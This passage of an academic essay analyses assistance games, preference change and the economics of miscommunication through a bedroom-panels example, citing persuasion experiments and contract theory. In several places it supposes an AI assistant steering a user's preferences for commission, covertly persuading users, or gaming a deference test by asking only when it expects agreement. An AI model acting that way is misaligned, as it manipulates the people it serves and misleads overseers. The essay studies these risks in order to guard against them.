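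Reflective endorsement is the last of the four, and many people would find it the most attractive, but applying it requires somebody to know what reflection would produce. The homeowner would probably endorse the change if she came to love the panels because she finally slept, but she might not if she merely got used to them because nobody offered to take them down. The payoffs are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Bob, whose example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story attached to the same mathematics.

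*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shifted over time. Some shifts may occur because a person is learning what she thinks, in which case an AI system should follow her later answers. Others may come from less careful deliberation and deserve less weight. How the system should treat a change therefore depends on its cause, which can't be determined from a record of the answers alone.

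### More cautious standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and some of the others try to rule out influence from the start. One forbids any policy that makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would without the assistant. This standard gives the right answer if the panels amount to manipulation, but it would also stop the assistant from telling her about flutter echo, and no teacher could meet it.

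The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only if every version of the person that could come about judges the policy at least as good as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the original Bob objects to any exposure.

In the bedroom example, ParetoUD has the opposite fault. If an untouched room is worth 0, the woman's earlier self, who wants plain walls, scores the two plans at 7 and 0, and her later self, who wants silence, scores them at 0 and 10. Neither plan leaves either self worse off than having no assistant, so both pass, including the one that changes her without asking. The panel plan would fail if her earlier self found panels uglier than bare plaster and scored them below 0. So the protection depends on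 the number someone assigns to how much her earlier self minds the panels.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They slightly overstate the case when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since a policy that is better for one self and worse for none would rule inaction out. Their larger complaint is fair, because an assistant that people talk to every day will influence them, and a standard has to say which influence is acceptable.

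They support this with a long review of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while stating them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Making a choice can also raise a person's opinion of what she chose, most often when her initial preference was weak or uncertain. This matters for assistance games, where a question is a way of finding out θ. A homeowner who has never compared silence with looks may form her preference while answering, and the wording of the question may affect that preference.

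Kanwal and Tran's model tracks the person's beliefs as well as her preferences, and it separates what the AI does from how designers have arranged the interaction. They propose to maximise an estimate of her well-being subject to limits on how the system may change her. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving and a long-term commitment. If Dₜ measures that conflict at time t, the total

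Σ γᵗ Dₜ

must stay below a chosen tolerance, where γ again sets how much later times count.

Another limit requires reflective endorsement, which Kanwal and Tran measure by how dissatisfied the person is with the whole history when she looks back from her final preferences. This version avoids guessing what ideal reflection would produce, but it has the same weakness as the final standard. After nine years with panels, the homeowner looks back and approves. She would object only if her later self still cared how the change came about. The other limits might rule out changes that this one allows, but the model is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure the layers and where to set the tolerances.

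### When preferences respond to play

The learning theorems for assistance games avoid the problem by assuming that the human's preferences follow a sequence fixed before play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove what goes wrong without that restriction, using an example with N ≥ 3 possible preferences and only N − 1 signals for the human. The players score 1 when the assistant names the human's current preference and 0 otherwise. An adversary who has seen the whole history chooses the next preference.

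The players may randomise, but only independently, because they can't coordinate a choice without the adversary anticipating it. They can succeed more than half the time on a preference only if the assistant responds to some signal with that preference more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one preference. With N − 1 signals, at least one preference has no such signal, and the adversary picks it. The players therefore average at most ½ per round.

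A fixed code chosen in hindsight would do better. It could give a signal to every preference except the one that came up least often, and so succeed in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. Over T rounds, the regret is at least

T × [(N − 1)/N − ½] = T × (N − 2)/(2N).

With three preferences and 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 1,667. It grows in proportion to T, so the average shortfall per round does not shrink with practice.

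This bound compares the players with the best code, whereas the paper's positive results guarantee only about 63% of what that code would earn. With three preferences, this lower target is 63% of two thirds, or about 0.42 per round, and the argument doesn't rule out reaching it. With five or more preferences, the lower target also exceeds ½, so the adversary can keep the players from reaching it too.

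The adversary is a worst case that picks whatever preference the players are least prepared for, unlike a person who gradually comes to want what her assistant does well. For such a person, assistance regret has a different defect. It compares the players with the best code for the preferences that actually occurred, so it judges each round by the preference held at the time. If the assistant could make the homeowner want panels in every round, always installing panels would be the best code in hindsight, and regret would stop growing. Successful manipulation would then count as excellent assistance. Fixing the sequence of preferences in advance rules out both this manipulation and the adversary.

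### A penalty on drift

One could instead let both sides change and charge them for changing too much. *Co-Alignment* does this in a method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, or BiCA. Its training objective includes the penalty

λᴬ [D(πᴬ, π₀ᴬ) − τᴬ]₊ + λᴴ [D(πᴴ, π₀ᴴ) − τᴴ]₊,

where A stands for the AI and H for the human. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it compares each side's current policy with the one it started from. Each side has an allowance τ, and the bracket counts only the drift beyond it. The weights λ rise during training when a side exceeds its allowance.

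The test was a navigation game on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI moved but could see only the nine squares around it, while the human saw the whole map and sent short signals such as a compass direction or a number. Both received the same reward of 50 for reaching the goal, with 1 deducted for each step, 5 for each collision and a little for each word. BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% for a version in which only the AI adapted.

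The "human" was a neural network, programmed to garble some of its signals and occasionally revise its code, so the result is weak evidence of how people would adapt. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of mutual adaptation, because the one-way version lacked several other components, including an instructor that gave guidance. In the paper's own follow-up tests, fifteen variants of BiCA succeeded in only 3–16% of games, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure because the paper describes the environment as the same. Variants with tight limits on drift did worse than those with loose limits, at 6% against 16%.

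Even with firmer numbers, the experiment would not be evidence about changing objectives, because the two players shared a reward that neither could alter. Only their behaviour drifted, and behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. If a homeowner who wants plain walls learns to say "plain", her policy has changed but her objective has not, and she would still be penalised. If instead she stops wanting plain walls and starts wanting silence, she may keep saying "quiet", and a penalty on her choice of words would not detect the change.

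### How far conversation moves people

The best recent evidence on how much an assistant can change a person concerns political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in an eight-week field experiment. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

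The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found an advantage for AI, also used open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that chatbots can't force people into such conversations, so survey experiments that assign people to them probably overstate the danger to democracies.

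This is reassuring about hidden steering, but less so for the homeowner. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a design assistant talks about walls from the start. She may also hold her view of wall finishes less firmly than a view on economic policy, and weak preferences seem to be the easiest to change.

People's opinions can also change while their objectives stay the same. Someone who wants cheaper food may turn against a tariff on learning that it raises prices. The experiment doesn't distinguish changes of this kind from changes in what people ultimately care about, which could be much smaller or slower.

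The effects of persuasion also fade. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), follow-ups to earlier chatbot experiments found about half of the effect still present after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. That is durable by the standards of social science, but the fading means that the result of applying a final-preference standard can depend on when preferences are measured. A homeowner might approve the panels on the day of the conversation and regret them a month later, when they are already on the wall.

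### Togetherness and autonomy

Pask saw a limit to how far participants should change each other. In his 1980 paper on togetherness, he warned that people joined too closely become either uniform or alienated. Two participants who come to share everything have nothing left to teach each other.

Design assistants could produce either outcome. If an assistant persuaded a million customers to want panels, they would all be satisfied but have much the same bedroom. Or a customer who noticed the pressure might stop telling the assistant what she thought. Kanwal and Tran cite some evidence of the first outcome, from research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse as a group. None of the standards in the table would detect this loss of diversity, since each measures one person's satisfaction at a time.

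Preserving autonomy might serve as the missing standard if it means protecting a person's ability to form and revise her own objectives. If it means leaving her preferences alone, it is the rule against influence again, and it forbids teaching. Pask's methods suggest a way to check that she still has this ability. After the homeowner changes her mind, she should be able to explain what she used to want and why, and to give a reason for the change that she can test without the assistant's help. She would pass if she changed her mind after hearing a sample panel deaden the traffic. If she had only grown used to panels by living with them for a year, she might be unable to say why she likes them.

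This test can give the wrong result, because a person can develop better taste without being able to explain it, and an assistant that earns a commission could give her a fluent reason for her new preference. The test also doesn't rank the plans that pass. If the homeowner would keep her autonomy with either the plain finish or the panels, choosing between them requires another standard. Autonomy therefore works better as a limit on what the assistant may do than as a measure of success.

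It also does not always set a clear limit. Suppose Alice asks an assistant for help with her diet and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. She made both requests freely and understood both, but the assistant can respect only one.

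## Can one model cover both meaning and incentives?

When the design assistant earns a commission of 0.3 on panels, the homeowner's expected payoff is 0.6 with neither a conversation nor a bonus, 0.5 with a conversation alone, 0.54 with a bonus of 0.1 alone and 0.8 with both. Economists call two measures complements when each is worth more with the other in place. Here the extra value is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.54 + 0.6 = 0.36, all from the 40% of cases in which she wants plain walls. The assistant will provide them only if it knows she wants them and has a reason to act on that. She then gets a room worth 1 and pays a bonus of 0.1, which leaves her 0.9 in 40% of cases, or 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average.

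With other numbers, the two measures would be substitutes. Suppose the assistant still gets 0.2 from a room that matches what she meant, but its commission is 0.05 and applies to the plain finish. Without a conversation, it expects 0.13 from the plain finish and 0.12 from panels, so it installs the plain finish and she gets 0.4. A conversation alone now gives her 0.9, because the assistant would rather have 0.2 for the right room than 0.05 for the wrong one. The bonus alone gives her 0.54, because it makes an uninformed assistant switch to panels. With both she gets 0.8, which is less than with conversation alone. She can't work out which case she is in from a theory of meaning or a theory of incentives alone.

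The original figure of 0.8 also assumes that the conversation succeeds completely. If the assistant ends up believing with probability r that she wants plain walls, it will install them only if

r(0.2 + b) ≥ (1 − r)(0.2 + b) + 0.3, which means b ≥ 0.3 / (2r − 1) − 0.2.

The necessary bonus b is 0.1 when the assistant is certain, 0.175 when it is 90% sure and 0.3 when it is 80% sure, so incentives become more expensive as the risk of misunderstanding grows.

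A less obvious assumption is that the assistant listens. With a bonus of 0.1, its expected payoff is 0.48 whether or not it understands her, so it would not listen if listening lowered that payoff even slightly.

### Codes, effort and missing words

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. The two services used some words differently. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) uses the incident to introduce a model in which an organisation chooses its own code.

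In the model, a salesman hears a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer. They can learn only K words, so each word covers a set of problems, and the engineer must search the set for the right one. Suppose 60% of customers want silence, 30% want plain walls and 10% want the desk taken away, and searching costs 1 for each possibility a word covers. With two words, the best code gives silence its own word, at an average cost of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Giving plain walls their own word would cost 1.7. In general, the best codes use precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. Crémer and colleagues also show that two groups of people with similar skills should either share one code or have entirely separate ones, with no partial overlap.

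This model explicitly represents the code, the limit on vocabulary and the cost of vagueness. The list of problems is fixed, and everyone wants to solve them as cheaply as possible. Crémer and colleagues deliberately leave out incentives, so in their model a salesman who earned more on some solutions would still describe the problem honestly. An earlier version, *Codes in organizations* (2004), considered strategic behaviour in adopting a code.

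*Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004) includes diverging interests and treats understanding as something both sides have to work for. The speaker puts effort x into explaining, the listener puts effort y into following, and the listener understands with probability xy. Each side's effort is worth more if the other tries harder, so communication can break down completely when neither expects the other to try.

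One of their surprising results is that better-aligned interests can leave the homeowner worse off. Suppose an assistant always gains when she accepts its recommendation, which is worth 1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant doesn't know whether it suits her. If the chance that it does is 0.45, she will refuse unless an explanation convinces her, so the assistant has to explain. When both make an effort of 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.45, or about 0.29, before the cost of listening. If the chance rises to 0.55, she would accept without an explanation, and an explanation could only lead her to refuse. The assistant therefore stops explaining, and she expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This is worse for her unless listening costs her more than about 0.19.

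This model represents payoffs and effort explicitly, but not language. The amount of background the two sides share affects how easily they communicate, but that background lies outside the model. When communication fails in the model, the listener remains uninformed, whereas an assistant that misreads "quiet" becomes confident in the wrong interpretation.

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) comes closer to that problem by making each person's vocabulary private information. In one of its examples, both sides have the same interests. Applied to panels, a homeowner might want any share of her wall covered, and she and the installer both lose the square of any error. She can always say nothing, and half of all homeowners also know the phrase "full treatment". In equilibrium, those who know the phrase use it if they want more than 0.618 of the wall covered, and the installer covers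 0.809 when he hears it. When a homeowner says nothing, he can't tell whether she lacks the phrase or chose not to use it, so he covers 0.427. He would cover 0.5 if he knew she lacked it and 0.309 if he knew she had it.

A gap in vocabulary can help when interests conflict. In the earlier example where the assistant recommends a share of wall, it could convey nothing once its bias reached 0.25. Suppose it can always say "some", but one time in ten it lacks the phrase "a lot", and the homeowner cannot tell when. An assistant with both phrases says "some" if it has found a share below one sixth. The homeowner covers 0.25 of the wall on hearing "some" and 0.583 on hearing "a lot". An assistant that has found exactly one sixth wants 0.417, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either phrase. Her average loss falls from 833 squared percentage points to 625, the lowest that even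 a neutral go-between could achieve. The gap helps because "some" might come from an assistant with no other phrase, so she covers more of the wall on hearing it than she otherwise would, which makes a biased assistant willing to say it.

*Communication under language barriers* (2019) generalises the result to any payoffs. Some pattern of missing words always does at least as well as the best cheap talk between people who share every word. But the pattern has to suit the conflict, so there is little reason to prefer a badly shared language.

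Blume and Board explicitly model both the conflict of interest and the uncertainty about language. They fix the possible messages, the possible states and the probability of each vocabulary. Nobody can learn a missing word or test whether the other side knows it. In equilibrium, each side knows how speakers with each vocabulary use that vocabulary. Hagenbach and Koessler relax this last condition in *Partial Language Competence*, where people have only a coarse idea, correct on average, of how others use messages that they themselves don't understand.

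### Promises that people must both understand and believe

Many working relationships depend on promises that no court could enforce. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, pays bonuses that managers and workers consider fair, but no manual can define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. Gibbons and Henderson (2012) argue in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* that such agreements have to solve the problems of credibility, whether others will believe a promise, and clarity, whether they will understand it.

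Their model of credibility compares three payoffs in each period: C from keeping a promise, D from breaking it, and P after the other side has stopped cooperating. Keeping it is worthwhile if

r < (C − P) / (D − C),

where r is the rate at which later payoffs lose value, including the chance that the relationship ends. In their example, C is 1, D is 2 and P is 0, so r must be below 1. In other words, a payoff next time must count for more than half as much as one now.

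The formula assumes that both sides can recognise a broken promise. Suppose the homeowner mistakes an honest job for a betrayal with probability m, and leaves when she does. Honesty is then worthwhile only if the next payoff counts for more than 0.5 / (1 − m) of a present one, which is 0.625 if she is wrong one time in five. If she is wrong half the time and never forgives, no amount of patience makes honesty worthwhile. The promise is no longer credible because she can't reliably tell whether it was kept, even though the temptation to cheat hasn't changed.

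Gibbons and Henderson also raise the reverse problem: when one party does something unexpected, the other has to decide whether to blame miscommunication or gaming, and diverging interests make it harder to settle the question by talking. They also point out that, besides the task, each party must understand what the other could do to break a promise or punish a breach, and what everyone would gain or lose. Their argument explicitly covers both clarity and credibility, but only credibility has a formal model. Gibbons has since adopted the economist Oliver Williamson's description of relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them", which suits agreements whose terms the parties work out as they go.

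An experiment on mergers shows how people react when a code fails and nobody has a reason to cheat. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, gave pairs of students the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the "manager", described eight of them in a set order, and the other, the "employee", had to pick them out. Both earned more the faster they finished. One pair first described a picture at length, mentioning three people, two computers, some charts and a woman with short blond hair, and eventually just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

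In 11 sessions, the researchers merged two pairs after 20 rounds by giving the manager from one pair an additional employee from the other.

| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Last round before the merger | 48 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 seconds |

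The old employee slowed down along with the new one. In five control sessions, groups of three worked together from the start and were as fast as pairs, so group size doesn't explain the slowdown. Before the merger, the students predicted that the ten merged rounds would take an average of 69 seconds, but they took an average of 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

The students also misjudged the cause. In one session, the manager identified a picture by its coffee mugs, while the new employee knew it by the cupboard at the back. When she asked about the cupboard, the manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" On a nine-point scale of competence, employees who changed managers rated their old manager 6.7 on average and their new one 4.8. Managers and their old employees recognised that the newcomer had the harder job, but still tended to rate the newcomer as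 less able.

The participants were students naming pictures, a task Weber and Camerer call a minimal version of culture. But the students' incentives were aligned, so their complaints can't reflect a real conflict of interest. If people blame each other's ability when only the words differ, a homeowner who knows about a commission may well blame it for an honest misreading. In a follow-up, *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), people bid for extra payments to join a merged group. Overall, they judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but the lowest bidders, who therefore joined, were too optimistic.

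### Terms that nobody wrote down

A bargain depends on more than shared words. Suppose a client agrees to pay a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the agreement doesn't mention it, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this comparison to argue that human contracts work because law and custom fill their gaps. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed, and both sides know this when they make the bargain.

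Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. Designers leave things out of reward functions for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. They can't foresee everything, working out the details takes effort, and they don't know how to express some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

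By the same argument, a failure to convey an objective can turn into a conflict of interest. The designer and the machine share a goal in principle, but once the machine begins to pursue a reward that fails to express that goal, each can do well at the other's expense. Explaining the original intention again may not end the conflict.

They consider a fixed list of norms as impossible to write as a complete contract, so a machine would need a way to find out which rules apply where it is working. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, for example, but wrong again if the patients believe the vase is sacred. The rules need not reflect shared values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue that conventions and institutions hold societies together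 even when people never agree on what matters. The homeowner and a fitter, for instance, may never agree about beige, but both know that the fitter shouldn't panel over the window.

Looking up a norm gives a machine knowledge of it, but the worker also had a reason to comply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking for such a reason in a robot's willingness to seek human input. This might signal how closely its objective matches the person's, because a badly aligned robot loses more when it is overruled. The bedroom example is consistent with this. Suppose an assistant lets the homeowner choose the finish herself instead of installing panels, and she pays no bonus. Its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.20 without a commission, but falls from 0.42 to 0.38 with the commission of 0.3 on panels. They warn that a strategic machine could exploit a simple version of this test by asking only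 when it expected to agree with the answer. For example, the assistant could consult her constantly about the colour of the panels.

### What a joint model would contain

A model that covers both misunderstanding and conflicting incentives has to let each side be uncertain about the other's objective and about what the other's messages mean. It also needs a test of understanding that takes time or effort, reasons to take the test honestly, and a way to add new concepts to the model.

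| Part | Meaning | In the bedroom example |
|---|---|---|
| θᴴ, θᴬ | What the human and the assistant each want, known at first only to themselves | Silence or plain walls; a commission or none |
| Cᴴ, Cᴬ | Each side's code: how likely a speaker is to use each phrase, given what the speaker wants | "Quiet" for both kinds of room, or only for silence |
| τ | 1 if they hold a teachback, 0 if not | The assistant draws the room it has in mind |
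| y | The result, which depends on how well the codes match and how hard each side tries | She approves or rejects the drawing |
| x | What the assistant finally does | Panels or a plain finish |
| w(x, y) | The payment, which can depend on the action and the test | A bonus for a room that matches the drawing |
| Ω | The outcomes they can currently think of | Two finishes, and later perhaps an empty corner |

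The payoffs are

Uᴴ = u(x; θᴴ) − w(x, y) − τcᴴ  
Uᴬ = v(x; θᴴ, θᴬ) + w(x, y) − τcᴬ,

where cᴴ and cᴬ are the costs of the teachback to each side. The assistant's payoff can depend on θᴴ because a satisfied customer may be worth something to it.

The older frameworks are special cases of this model. It reduces to an assistance game if v equals u, both sides bear the same costs and neither pays the other. It becomes a contract theory problem if both sides know that their codes match. Without the payoffs, it is roughly the part of Pask's theory that concerns reaching and testing agreement.

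In the bedroom example, this model gives the assistant a reason to listen. Suppose listening lowers its payoff by 0.02. Understanding her changes what it does only when she wants plain walls, so with a bonus of b it gains 0.4(b − 0.1) by understanding. This gain offsets the 0.02 only if b is at least 0.15, which leaves her with 0.75 instead of 0.8. Alternatively, she could keep the bonus at 0.1 and refuse to place an order until the assistant passes a teachback. It would then have to choose between 0.46 and nothing, so it would listen. But this threat works only if she can turn to another assistant. If she can't, the assistant can ignore the threat, because it knows she would rather have panels at 0.6 than no work done.

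The homeowner must also mark the test honestly. She could avoid paying the bonus by complaining falsely about the finished room, but she would gain nothing by lying about the drawing, because rejecting a correct drawing means more talk and approving a wrong one means a bad room. The approved drawing can also go into the contract. A judge who never heard the conversation can compare a wall with a drawing without knowing what anyone meant by "quiet". Teachback then turns a private understanding into a term that an outsider can enforce, which Pask never used it to do.

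### Telling a misreading from a motive

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't work out what a speaker means without assuming something about what she believes, or the reverse, because what she says depends on both. Her desires add a third unknown. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result for machines that infer preferences from behaviour. Any pattern of choices fits many combinations of a goal and a way of choosing. For example, a homeowner who always chooses panels may love silence and choose well, or hate silence and choose badly. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't reliably identify the right one.

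Giving meaning and motive separate symbols in a model can still be useful when a single choice can't distinguish them, because behaviour under different conditions can reveal more. In this example, the homeowner wants plain walls, and three assistants would all install panels if she did nothing more. Each faces the same four conditions as before, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Assistant | Neither | Conversation only | Bonus only | Both |
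|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads her, no commission | Panels | Plain | Panels | Plain |
| Understands her, earns a commission | Panels | Panels | Plain | Plain |
| Misreads her, earns a commission | Panels | Panels | Panels | Plain |

Each row is different, so varying both the conversation and the pay identifies the cause. A homeowner with one bedroom can't run this experiment, but a regulator or a consumer group with many test accounts could.

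The experiment assumes that a conversation changes only what the assistant understands and that a bonus changes only what it wants. An assistant that expected to be tested could also install a plain finish after a conversation to appear to have honestly misunderstood. When the assistant is software, there is some evidence besides its behaviour, because the commission appears in somebody's accounts.

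The homeowner's own mind is harder to investigate. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that helps people change their habits, such as an assistant that reminds a user to exercise. If the user stops exercising, he may need more help or his goals may have changed, and his behaviour could look the same either way. The paper proposes that the assistant ask him. It also distinguishes between an assistant whose model of the user differs from his model of himself and one whose help doesn't match his needs.

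Asking the homeowner is sensible, but she answers in words, so Davidson's problem returns. He argued that interpretation has to start from charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. That assumption, rather than any evidence, rules out the possibility that she hates silence and always chooses badly. A joint model would have to start from the same assumption. It can show which conclusions depend on it, but no amount of data on her choices would remove the need for such an assumption.

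### Is a code just another part of the type?

An economist might say that no new model is needed, because a player's type can include anything she knows privately, including her vocabulary. The bedroom example would then have four types of homeowner, because she might want either of two things and might either call both "quiet" or distinguish them. Blume and Board accept the formal point. Their results would stay the same if a word that somebody doesn't know were represented as one she could use only at a prohibitive loss in payoff. They keep vocabulary separate because the players care about the wall and value information about vocabulary only as a means to that end.

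Keeping vocabulary and objectives separate is also practical, because different remedies act on different parts of the type. A modeller who merges the two into one list can still calculate an equilibrium, but has to separate them again to see which remedy would help. With ten objectives and ten cards, merging also turns 3.6 million possible codes into over 36 million types, to which both players must already have assigned probabilities.

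The economist has a good answer to the worry that, under this approach, people may be unsure of each other's vocabulary, of what others believe about their own, and so on without end. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, find that when interests coincide, this regress by itself has a negligible effect on expected payoffs.

Equilibrium is a bigger difficulty, because in a Nash equilibrium each player in effect knows how the other uses every message. A model with a large set of types can describe a person who lacks a word, but in equilibrium the parties have already learned how people with each vocabulary talk. Weber and Camerer's merged groups spent several rounds learning this, and it took longer than they had expected.

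### Concepts that nobody listed

A follower of Pask would object that the joint model still requires the modeller to list in advance any idea that the two participants might reach together, when producing such ideas is the purpose of conversation.

Models of growing awareness are the most direct reply, because they let the list, Ω, get longer during the interaction. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising beliefs when this happens. Under their rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, possibilities already on the list keep their relative odds. Suppose the assistant learns that "quiet" might mean a room with no trace of work in it and gives this a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of silence and plain walls then fall from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, which preserves the odds of 3 to 2. Unlike ordinary Bayesian updating, the rule lets a probability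 rise from zero.

The rule works well when a new possibility leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged, but it gives no basis for assigning the new possibility 0.2 instead of 0.02. Some discoveries also change the old odds. When the homeowner heard flutter echo between her bare walls, she might have realised that the sound was what she had disliked about the room all along, which would change the odds between the old possibilities. Pask's entailment meshes suggest that this is common, because a new topic can alter how a person derives the old ones. The reply therefore shows that a formal model can include a new concept after somebody has thought of it, but it doesn't explain where the concept comes from.

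We can at least use a joint model to work out whether anyone would tell the customer about an option she hasn't considered. Suppose the assistant knows that a bookcase would stop the echo and be worth 1 to her, while panels would be worth 0.7. She has never thought of a bookcase and would be satisfied with panels. The assistant gets 0.6 for selling her panels (0.2 for a satisfied customer, 0.3 in commission and the bonus of 0.1), but only 0.3 for the bookcase. The bonus for satisfaction therefore rewards the assistant for not mentioning the bookcase.

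She can't offer a special bonus for an idea she hasn't had. She could pay the assistant a share s of whatever the result turns out to be worth to her, but it would mention the bookcase only if

0.2 + s ≥ 0.5 + 0.7s,

which requires s to be 1 and leaves her with nothing. Advice from someone who earns no commission would almost certainly be cheaper.

People also prepare for the unexpected by agreeing on general principles. In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works with pairs of buyers and sellers who traded repeatedly. The pairs knew that the rules of the game would change but not how, and they could make a non-binding agreement beforehand. Before the change, the researchers described several possible versions of it and asked participants what the agreement required in each case and, separately, what they expected people to do. This let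 the researchers measure shared understanding apart from willingness to act on it.

Pairs that had agreed on a broad principle earned more after the change than pairs with a narrow rule. They were no more likely to agree about what they ought to do, but they were more likely to do it. To test whether principles caused the improvement, Gibbons and colleagues nudged other pairs into stating one. More of those pairs settled on the efficient quality straight after the change, but they did no better in the long run. Some buyers paid less than the sellers thought they had agreed, and the two sides came into conflict over the price.
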